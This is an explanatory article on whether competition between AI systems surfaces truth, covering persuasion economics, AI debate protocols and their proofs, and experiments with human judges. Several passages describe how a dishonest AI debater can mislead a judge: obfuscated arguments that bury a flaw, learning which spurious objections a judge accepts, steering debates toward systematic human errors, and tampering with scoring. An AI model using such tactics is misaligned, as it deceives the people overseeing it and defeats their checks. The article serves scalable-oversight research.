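# When adversarial competition between AI systems surfaces truth and when it rewards deception

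## What makes a contest of arguments favour the truth

In adversarial competition between AI systems, two or more systems, or the companies that run them, try to win over the same audience. This has become a subject in AI safety because people now take answers from AI systems that they lack the time and expertise to check. A second system that stands to gain from exposing the first one's mistakes may do the checking for them, but it may also learn to mislead them better than its rival does. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) observe in *Competition in Persuasion* that a long tradition in political and legal thought holds that competition brings out information, a belief that has helped to justify free speech, media ownership rules and the adversarial courtroom. Their mathematical results support this belief only with qualifications, because in some settings competing parties reveal less than they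 would if they colluded.

In a debate protocol, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Suppose one system falsely claims that a certain household filter removes 99 per cent of the lead from tap water, when the true figure is 60 per cent once the cartridge is a month old. Its opponent wins only if the judge disbelieves the claim, so the opponent searches the manufacturer's laboratory report, finds the line about old cartridges and shows it to the judge. If the judge can read a laboratory report, the false claim should lose.

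Now suppose an AI system writes the same sentence for an advertisement. A shopper sees it for a few seconds and has no way to measure lead at home. A rival manufacturer could pay for a test, but the advertisement has no space for a reply, and even if a bad result became known, the customers who stopped buying the filter would be split among ten other brands. The rival therefore doesn't pay for the test, and the claim goes unanswered.

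The claim is equally false in the debate and the advertisement, but the two settings differ in four ways. The first is the competence of the judge, which is whoever decides the contest, such as a person, a jury, an editor, a customer or an AI model. A competent judge can tell a sound objection from one that merely sounds good. The second is how much time, money or computation it takes to find out whether a claim is true. Reading a report takes far less than commissioning a test. Third, only the debate allows rebuttal, where an opponent's answer to a claim reaches the same judge before the decision. Fourth, the debate is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. (Economists call a contest constant-sum if the payoffs add up to some other fixed number, and the incentives are the same.) The advertisement is not zero-sum, because when the filter company loses a customer,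 no single rival can count on gaining one.

A contest is truth-tracking if true claims win more often than false ones, so that honesty is rewarded. The original debate proposal, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues published in 2018, rests on the hope that debate has this property. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a contest in which each system aims only to win, and honesty should be the winning strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." To test whether the opposition itself helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, possibly the wrong one, and nobody opposes it.

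### Checkable evidence and cheap talk

Whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one depends a good deal on what the parties can present to the judge. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and the judge cannot check, such as "ours is the best filter on the market". They call a message verifiable if the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. The page from the laboratory report is verifiable if the judge can confirm where it came from.

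Cheap talk from two opponents tends to tell a judge little. The manufacturer would praise the filter whether it was good or bad, and the rival would criticise it either way, so a judge who understands this learns nothing from either. But Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 2002 result by Marco Battaglini that when a question has several dimensions and there are two senders, it is generally possible to construct an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which no party gains by departing alone) in which cheap talk reveals everything. This result shows only that full revelation is possible. For checkable evidence, economists have shown what must happen given the right assumptions, starting with the case of a single seller and no competition.

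Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model is cheaper over its lifetime, fuel included. Even if the chart is accurate, a shrewd buyer will wonder about the charts he left at the office, and this suspicion can lead almost every seller to disclose quality. Suppose that furnaces are rated from 1 to 10, with each rating equally likely, that the seller can prove the rating or keep quiet, and that the buyer pays according to the rating she expects. If she assumes that a silent seller has an average furnace, rated 5.5, then every seller with a 6 or better will prove it. The silent sellers now have ratings from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 prove theirs too. The average among the silent falls to 2, and sellers with a 3 disclose. It then falls to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 disclose. Only sellers with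 a 1 stay silent, so the buyer is right to assume that a silent seller has the worst furnace.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (a 1985 working paper, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked what competition between interested parties adds. Defenders of adversarial systems seldom mention their finding that competition may be unnecessary if the judge is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and what the parties want, because the judge's scepticism alone is enough to draw out the evidence.

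This requirement is hard to meet, though, because the buyer must know that a rating exists, that the seller has it and that the seller would show a good one. A shopper who has never heard that filter cartridges wear out will not notice that the figure for old cartridges is missing. Laboratory experiments suggest that buyers fall somewhat short of the ideal even in simple settings. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that sellers often report selectively and that buyers bid sceptically in response, but not sceptically enough to compensate fully. Competition did lead sellers to disclose more.

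### When opposed interests can replace a sophisticated judge

Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A naive judge believes whatever the evidence so far suggests and draws no conclusions from silence. If such a judge believes that the filter removes 80 per cent of the lead when the truth is 60, the error hurts the rival, who holds the proof and so shows it. If the judge believes the figure is 40 per cent, the manufacturer shows the same proof. One party or the other gains by speaking until the judge believes the true figure, so the judge doesn't need to know anything about filters or the motives of the people who sell them.

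Gentzkow and Kamenica state that full revelation is the only equilibrium if, in every possible state of the world, some party wants the judge to know that state. Rivalry alone does not guarantee that such a party exists. Two filter makers may compete for every customer and still share an interest in hiding the fact that all cartridges age badly. Competition does not protect an unsophisticated judge in such a case. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that, outside the favourable cases, good decisions require both competing parties and a sceptical judge.

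The argument assumes that nobody can forge evidence, that the party harmed by an error already has the proof and can present it at no cost before the decision, and that the judge reads and understands everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica explicitly make an assumption like the last one in their own model, where no party can drown out another's information with a mass of useless messages. That assumption is somewhat less plausible when an AI system can write thousands of words a minute.

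Their best-known example shows how much depends on what each party can talk about. Two firms each make one drug. Each drug works well for a given customer with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Half of the customers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy it only if they think it has more than an even chance of working well. Each firm either keeps silent or publishes trial results that show every customer whether its own drug will work for them.

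If both firms keep silent, each sells to 25 per cent of customers, because the cautious half buys nothing. If only one publishes, it sells to 20 per cent and its silent rival to 40, because the results are bad four times out of five and the customers who always buy then go to the rival. If both publish, each sells to 34 per cent. Each firm therefore sells more by keeping silent, whatever the other does (25 against 20, or 40 against 34), so neither publishes and the customers learn nothing. A cartel maximising joint sales would have published everything.

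The firms would hide everything even without the cautious customers, whose presence means that the game is not constant-sum. Suppose that every customer always buys something, so that each sale for one firm is a lost sale for the other. If both firms stay silent or both publish, each takes 50 per cent of sales. If only one publishes, it takes 20 per cent and its silent rival takes 80. Each firm therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. Opposed interests do little for the truth when each side can produce evidence only about itself.

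The result reverses if each firm can publish trials of the other's drug. In the original example, a firm that exposes its silent rival raises its share of customers from 25 per cent to 40, and full revelation becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this by calling a setting Blackwell-connected, after the statistician David Blackwell, if each party, whatever the others do, can on its own bring the judge to any better-informed position that the parties could reach together. They prove that competition is guaranteed not to reduce information, whatever the parties want, if and only if the setting is Blackwell-connected.

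Even then, timing matters, because the theorem assumes that the parties speak simultaneously. When they take turns, each may withhold a fact it would like the judge to know because the other's reply might reveal something worse. For example, two rival companies with embarrassing records in common might both avoid the subject.

Some of these results do not require the competitors to be fully opposed. Collina and colleagues describe a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each with a preference for good treatment but also a bias towards the drugs of the company that built or sponsored it. Because every drug has a single manufacturer, the biases are zero-sum among the models, and if all the relevant companies take part, the average of the models' preferences equals the doctor's. In any equilibrium, no company would gain by switching its model to complete candour, so the companies would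 not gain on average. Because their average preferences match the doctor's, the doctor would not gain from the switch either, and so must already be doing as well as a perfectly loyal adviser would allow. If some weighted average of the models' preferences matches the doctor's only to within an error ε, the doctor loses at most 2ε.

The proof is elegant, but it assumes a lot about the doctor. She must know how each model behaves and respond optimally to all of them, and a candid model must be equally useful to her whichever company switches to candour. If one manufacturer leaves the market, the biases may no longer cancel out.

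### A small model of fallible judges

All of these theorems assume a judge who never mistakes a bad objection for a good one. The following model, which uses invented numbers for illustration, drops that assumption. A claimant makes a claim and an opponent looks for a flaw in it. If the claim is false, the opponent finds a real flaw with probability r. The judge accepts a valid objection with probability j. An opponent who finds no flaw bluffs with a spurious objection, one that sounds damaging but identifies no real error, and the judge accepts it with probability f. The claim wins if the judge rejects the objection.

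A true claim has no flaw to find, so it always meets a bluff and wins with probability 1 − f. A false claim meets a valid rebuttal with probability r and a bluff with probability 1 − r, and therefore wins with probability 1 − [rj + (1 − r)f]. The difference between the two is the advantage of honesty:

(1 − f) − (1 − [rj + (1 − r)f]) = r(j − f)

Suppose a careful judge accepts 80 per cent of valid rebuttals (j = 0.8) and 20 per cent of spurious ones (f = 0.2), and the opponent finds 90 per cent of real flaws. True claims then win 80 per cent of the time and false ones 26 per cent. If f rises to 0.7 while j and the opponent's skill stay the same, true claims win 30 per cent of the time and false ones 21 per cent. The advantage of true claims shrinks from 54 percentage points to 9.

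The contest before this easily swayed judge is still truth-tracking, but its verdicts can be wrong more often than right. If 30 per cent of all claims are false, the careful judge reaches the right verdict 78 per cent of the time and the easily swayed judge 45 per cent. Someone who heard no rebuttals and believed every claim would be right 70 per cent of the time. Hearing rebuttals can therefore make a weak judge less accurate than believing every claim would, mainly because rebuttals give that judge many bad reasons to reject true claims.

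So far the opponent searches as a matter of course. Searching takes effort, however, and an opponent can always skip it and go straight to the bluff. Let c be the cost of a search, G the opponent's gain from winning, and q the share of claims that are false. A search makes a difference only if the claim is false and the flaw turns up, in which case the opponent's chance of winning rises from f to j. Searching therefore pays when

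q · r(j − f) · G > c

With q = 0.3, G = 100 and c = 10, a search has an expected gain of 0.3 × 0.54 × 100 = 16.2 when the judge is careful, well above its cost of 10. If ten rivals share that gain equally, each can expect only 1.62, which is less than the cost, so none will search.

| | Careful judge (f = 0.2) | Easily swayed judge (f = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that win | 80% | 30% |
| False claims that win | 26% | 21% |
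| Correct verdicts when 30% of claims are false | 78% | 45% |
| Value of a search to a sole opponent | 16.2 | 2.7 |
| Value of a search to each of ten rivals | 1.62 | 0.27 |

The win rates and verdicts in the table assume that somebody searches for evidence. If a search costs more than it is worth, nobody searches, so r is effectively zero, every rebuttal is a bluff, and true and false claims win equally often. With the easily swayed judge, this happens even when there is only one opponent. It would happen even if every claim were false, because a search would then be worth 9 and still cost 10. A bad judge therefore not only decides badly but also makes it pointless to look for evidence that would improve the decision.

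Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when information is costly, having many parties creates a public-goods problem, because each would like another to pay for it. Kartik, Lee and Suen, in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, show that this problem can outweigh the benefit of hearing from more parties. Under some conditions, when disclosing checkable evidence is costly, each party reveals less if it expects the others to reveal more, and the judge can end up worse off with additional parties.

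There is also a limit to how honest a contest of this kind can make people, much as there is with tax inspections. With the careful judge and a single opponent, searching is worthwhile only while more than about 18.5 per cent of claims are false (10 divided by 54). If the share falls below that, the opponent stops searching and lying becomes safe again.

Each of the four features appears in these formulas. The judge's competence is the gap j − f. A high j alone does not help, since a judge who accepts every objection has j = 1 and f = 1. Verification cost is c, and it also affects r, because an opponent on a fixed budget finds fewer of the flaws that take more work to find. Rebuttal gives j and f their effect. Without it, no objection reaches the judge, both probabilities are in effect zero, and every claim wins, as the filter advertisement did. Whether the contest is zero-sum determines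 G. In a two-sided contest the opponent gains everything the claimant loses, but in a market the loss may go to ten firms, or to nobody if the disappointed customer stops buying filters.

Strength in one feature cannot make up for the absence of another. Honesty has no advantage unless an opponent can find the flaw in a dishonest argument and the judge can tell a valid rebuttal from a spurious one.

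The model omits the claimant's reply to the rebuttal, which might help an honest claimant expose a bluff or a dishonest one obscure a valid point. It also omits penalties for spurious critiques and any loss of reputation. It treats a win as worth the same whether the claim was true or false, but in practice winning with a lie is often worth more. For example, "removes 99 per cent" sells more filters than "removes 60 per cent". Before the careful judge, lying is the better strategy if winning with a lie is worth more than about 3.1 times as much as winning with the truth (80 divided by 26). Before the easily swayed judge, the threshold is only 1.4 times.

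For AI systems, the most serious simplification is treating r, j and f as constants, because the competitors have an incentive to change them. A claimant can lower r by stretching a false argument over so many steps that the opponent runs out of time before reaching the flawed one. A system that argues before the same judge many thousands of times in training can raise f by learning which spurious critiques that judge tends to accept and using them more often.

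## Debate protocols with mathematical guarantees

The rules of a contest partly determine how often an opponent finds a real flaw. Since 2018, computer scientists have looked for rules that let an honest AI system expose any lie with a manageable amount of work, while the judge does very little. They have proved that such rules exist for certain kinds of argument, provided that the judge correctly answers one small question at the end.

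### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debate on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems see the same question, and each states an answer. Each chooses its own answer instead of being assigned one to defend, so both may give the same answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". After training, the systems need only state their answers, because training under the threat of debate should have taught them to answer honestly.

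In one of the paper's examples, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, prices, the weather in February and every other destination, but this debate follows a single line of argument. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, since Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. The judge sees only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but that path is evidence about the whole tree if both debaters always choose their strongest reply.

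Irving and colleagues treated whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one as a question for experiments, and they ran a small one with images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a neural network that named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels of an image. In the debate, one program argued for the right digit and another for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in total. The judge sided with the honest program 88.9 per cent of the time, but only 74.4 per cent if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit beforehand. The programs could select pixels but not fake them, so the experiment tested debate with verifiable evidence, not with claims the judge couldn't check.

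### Why taking turns helps a weak judge

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they require. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger than P or NP.

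Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. Working alone, H can answer questions in P. If a powerful system hands it solutions to check, it can answer questions in NP. With an opponent in the game, H can settle whether Alice has a statement x that survives every reply y that Bob could make:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. A standard theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE can take this form with a polynomial number of turns. A polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

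For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are actually 6. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to 7. Bob chooses the half where he disputes her count, and she must then split that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides her count | Half that Bob disputes |
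|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 15, 0 in 16 | 15 |

The judge checks four small additions and then whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. However she divided her false total, at least one half would have had a false count. If she had said 6 and given the true counts throughout, Bob could not have won. For the numbers up to about a billion, the debate needs only 30 splits, and the judge still tests a single number.

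Irving and colleagues offered the theorem as an analogy, because no real system plays perfectly. In the example, perfect play requires Bob to know at every step which of Alice's two counts is false. He can work that out for 16 numbers, but not for all the numbers with 300 digits.

### Obfuscated arguments

In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many parts that neither side can find the error with reasonable effort, even though both know that some part must be wrong. The researcher Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates between people about physics questions.

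Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which Alice claims that a number N is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters know from the Miller–Rabin test that N is not prime. The test is fast but doesn't reveal the factors, and RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding them. Alice divides the numbers from 1 to N into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. When Bob disputes a range, she divides that range again. To win, he must keep choosing a range that contains a factor, which he cannot do without breaking the encryption.

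The same trick works without cryptography if the subject is complicated enough. Suppose each claim depends on ten smaller ones and the debate goes down six levels. The argument then has a million final claims. If one of them is false and Bob can only guess where it is, he will reach it about once in a million debates. In the model of fallible judges above, r is then almost zero, so the judge's competence makes almost no difference.

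The judge also cannot reject every argument that Bob says must contain an undiscovered error, because Bob could say the same about a long, sound argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be correct. The 2018 guarantee therefore fails for debaters with limited computing power, even when the honest one knows the right answer.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could check given enough time. Bob, who can read any argument Alice is able to write, points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer defend the claim that N is prime by endlessly splitting ranges, because an argument covering every possible factor would be far too long to write.

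The protocol is doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work is of order T log T, only slightly more than it takes to write the argument. The number of human judgements does not depend on T. Both limits hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also deal with judges who disagree. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She leaves one out and estimates that 75 per cent of people would agree it has such a flaw. If Bob disputes her estimate, several people look at the study. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75 per cent, and otherwise Bob wins.

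Small errors in many such estimates could add up to a false conclusion, so the theorem includes a number K, which limits how far the final answer can shift when human judgements shift slightly. The number of judgements needed grows with K², and the method reduces the judge's work only if K is well below the square root of T. So even this protocol works best for arguments whose conclusions don't change much when individual steps are slightly off.

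The 2023 protocol also fixed a problem that Irving and colleagues had noticed in their proposal. When an argument relies on a random process, such as a weather simulation, Alice could choose a series of random outcomes that each look plausible but are very unlikely together. Under the new rules, each debater independently picks a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the outcome, so neither can control it.

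These proofs depend on competition between the systems. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a weak checker can verify the results of a single powerful, untrusted system if the problem has an exact mathematical definition. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that those theorems fail when the calculation depends on human judgements that the checker can ask for but cannot analyse. Adding a competing system makes efficient checking possible again in these cases.

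The drawback is the length of the argument. A system that wrote software would have to explain why every piece of its code worked, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. The 2018 proposal was attractive because it let the debaters go straight to the disputed point.

### Estimating instead of searching

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced prover-estimator debate in 2025. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into parts step by step, but Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each part is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how large an error she exposes.

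Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10 per cent chance of being false. The part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that part in the same way, his next error is about one point. Alice earns almost nothing and loses the debate because she cannot locate the flaw either. In the original game, that ignorance protected her.

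Bob can find suitable estimates by practising against Alice and correcting the estimates whenever she can distinguish them from the truth. This takes more computation than Alice uses, but the excess is limited if she divides each claim into only a few parts. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts, which is about a billion for ten parts.

Bob can now threaten an honest Alice's argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. Suppose that her argument has 100 parts, all true and all necessary, and Bob gives each an independent 99 per cent chance of being true. His estimates multiply to a 37 per cent chance that the whole argument is true, though each is off by only one percentage point. The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable (pronounced "rho-stable") if, whenever each part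 has at most a probability ε of differing from its true value, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. The argument with 100 necessary parts has a ρ of 100, whereas one that draws on many independent pieces of evidence can have a ρ of 3 or 4.

An honest Alice can secure a positive reward, whatever Bob does, if she has a stable argument whose parts she can resolve. An honest Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average reward even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. If Alice is right but can find only unstable arguments, she loses. The protocol thus rejects some true claims to keep out false ones, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. They also report that the main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as authors for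 the July 2026 version.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine that Alice must defend a statistical assumption she made in a social science research project. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it.

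Suppose that Alice says two thirds of the papers support the assumption, when in fact no majority does. She must then have wrongly counted at least one sixth of all the papers, which is the difference between two thirds and a half. Bob picks one paper at random from those that she says are supportive. His chance of picking a wrongly counted one is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

He doesn't need to know in advance which papers she has misrepresented. Ten independent checks like this would catch her about 94 per cent of the time, whether there were 90 papers or 90,000.

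If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one wrongly counted paper would make her conclusion false. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it by checking one of the 50 at random, and he would have to check them all to be sure. The rules therefore let him object that her claim is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately.

Fractional block sensitivity measures this sensitivity, and it equals the ρ in the stability condition. Bob gives each part of Alice's argument a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that allows this is ρ. If her conclusion is false and he picks a part at random, in proportion to the weights, the chance that the part is false is at least 1/ρ. For example, if Alice says that 66 of 99 papers are supportive, at least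 17 of them must be wrong for her conclusion to be false. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, and the total is about 3.9.

| Papers Alice says are supportive, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn her conclusion | Chance that one check finds an error | ρ | ρ⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 2.2 | 23 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 227 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 7,061 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 6,250,000 |

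The last column matters because the judge may be unable to tell whether a paper is sound. Alice then has to defend the paper with further claims, Bob picks one of those, and they repeat this for d levels until they reach a question the judge can answer. If Alice's original claim was false, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking another false claim at each level, and so at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching her at the end. Repeating the debate on the order of ρᵈ log n times, where n is the length of the question, makes it almost certain that he will. With four levels and 99 parts to every claim, an exhaustive check would cover about 96 million final claims. If ρ is 4, the factor ρᵈ in the number of debates is 256.

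Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. They consider a checker who sees the entire argument, has the help of an honest Bob and consults human judgement m times. If the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every level, there is always some set of final answers that would reverse the conclusion if changed, and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of consulting any of them. When m is much smaller than ρᵈ, the checker would usually miss the change. To be right at least 90 per cent of the time whether or not those answers are changed, the checker must consult human judgement at least 0.8ρᵈ times, or 205 times when ρ and d are both 4.

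The new protocol also has a stronger equilibrium than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Bob uses the same rule for picking claims against every Alice. The older protocol guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response. For every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who beats her, but a different Alice may require a different Bob. In training, where both systems keep changing, Bob could be learning to beat a strategy that Alice has already abandoned. The older guarantee also holds only on average, so it permits dishonest answers to a small share of questions, whereas the new one holds for each question.

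Neither protocol can check fragile arguments efficiently. If Alice's case is a proof with 99 steps, all of which must be correct, ρ is 99 and picking steps at random is no better than checking them all. If 50 of 99 papers really support the assumption, an honest Alice loses unless she can find more robust evidence. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that people should distrust any argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong.

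Competition may be unnecessary when an argument's conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the human answers it relies on. Li and colleagues cite July 2026 work by Chen, Kalai and Xi, who found that a single untrusted system can prove such conclusions efficiently. Milgrom and Roberts similarly found that a sufficiently sophisticated judge can do without competing parties.

### How little the judge has to read

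Human judges have limited time, and a debate between AI systems can be extremely long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) works out how many bits (binary digits) the judge must read to reach the right verdict. It starts with problems that a logic circuit can solve. A circuit of size s has s gates, each of which combines two bits into one.

Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit with s gates. If her final answer is wrong, at least one of these outputs doesn't follow from the inputs to its gate, and Bob writes down the number of one such gate. The judge reads this number, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then reads the gate's two inputs and the output Alice gave for it, which take one bit each. The judge therefore reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. Doubling the size of the circuit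 adds only one bit.

The researchers then apply the same trick to the judge's own reasoning. Alice writes out the steps the judge would have taken, and Bob points to a mistake. This shows that the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, a number that grows in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length n, for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice that depends only on the question's length.

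If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, any protocol needs at least log₂(n) bits, or about 20 for a question a million bits long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe 20 as roughly what a judge would need in practice, but it is the minimum. For a problem that required a circuit of a trillion gates, their upper limit would be 43 bits, which is less than six letters of ordinary text take up on a computer.

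These debaters again have unlimited computing power, and whether the result holds without it is an open question. The theorem removes the judge's burden of reading, but it doesn't make obfuscated arguments easier to refute, because Bob still has to find the faulty gate. The entire verdict also depends on a handful of bits, which is safe only if the judge evaluates them correctly.

### What the proofs assume

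All the protocols depend on debaters playing the strategies that the theorems describe. Irving and colleagues warned that training might cycle instead. Two systems could learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, after which one starts lying again and wins for a while. The game must also remain zero-sum. If a system found a way to tamper with the scoring so that both debaters won, neither would have any reason to expose the other's lies.

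*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what someone would need to show to argue that debate had made an AI system safe. The requirements include a solution to obfuscated arguments, guarantees that training explores enough possible strategies, and good human input.

The guarantees depend on good human input. The proofs represent human judgement as an oracle that answers any question, and they define its answers as true. If people are wrong about the final question, the protocols will produce the wrong result. Suppose that in the caffeine review 75 per cent of people see a flaw in a sound study. Alice then wins by predicting that 75 per cent of them will see it. Consulting more people makes the estimate of their opinion more precise but does not correct the opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results could extend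 to an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers how a debate protocol might work despite systematic errors in human answers. A debate is meant to shorten a larger computation in which people would answer every final question, and Irving assumes they would get some unknown fraction ε of those questions wrong. The researcher Wei Dai replied by asking how anyone would decide what value of ε to assume.

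A stable argument offers some protection here. If each final answer is wrong with probability at most ε, applying the stability condition level by level shows that the conclusion of an argument with d levels is wrong with probability at most ρᵈε. If ε is 0.1 per cent and ρ is 4, this limit is 1.6 per cent for two levels and 25.6 per cent for four. With five or more levels, the limit exceeds 100 per cent and no longer offers any protection.

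Systematic errors are worse than random ones because people are wrong about certain questions nearly every time, and the debaters influence which question reaches the judge. A judge who is right about 99.9 per cent of all questions might still be wrong about most of the ones a skilled liar would steer the debate towards. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Voudouris et al., 2026) similarly argues that a judge's average accuracy matters less than worst-case accuracy over all the claims an adversary could bring the debate round to.

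Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might simply believe whatever fits their existing opinions, and the first solution they listed was a majority vote among several judges. This works well if the judges make their mistakes independently. When each is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 90 per cent of the time and a majority of seven about 97 per cent. But if all the judges are wrong about the same 20 per cent of questions, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time no matter how many vote. Voudouris and co-authors predicted that majority voting would preserve shared biases however large the jury, a pattern that later appeared in an experiment with panels of identical AI judges. They consider jury diversity, deliberation, the reliability of jurors' confidence and the mixing of people with AI systems to be open questions.

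Such shared errors could realistically occur. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they check the work of more capable AI models. Irving observes that this kind of bias can corrupt the underlying computation before the debate protocol is applied, so people would reach the wrong conclusion even if they patiently answered every question in the tree. He gives the example of AI systems that do safety research under human supervision. People like to believe that a new safety scheme will work, which would give an advantage to a debater arguing that it will.

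## AI debates judged by people

Experiments with human judges test whether people pick the right answer more often after reading a whole debate than they would without it, a simpler question than the one the proofs address. In the earliest of these experiments, reading the debate did not make people more accurate.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The judges, 194 online workers, had only 90 seconds with each story. In different rounds, they saw the story alone, the story with short passages the writers had chosen as evidence, or the story with both the passages and the arguments. The passages made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy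 further.

Neither writer had answered the other's argument. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, the judges chose the right answer 74.8 per cent of the time without arguments and 72.2 per cent with arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

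### What a hidden text adds

The results changed when the judges could not see the story. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which only the debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team, could read it. They could show the judge short quotes that the software certified as word for word. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

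When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 per cent of the time in debates and 80 per cent in consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at finding new evidence. In its debates, 35 per cent of the quoted material repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3 per cent when people debated. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

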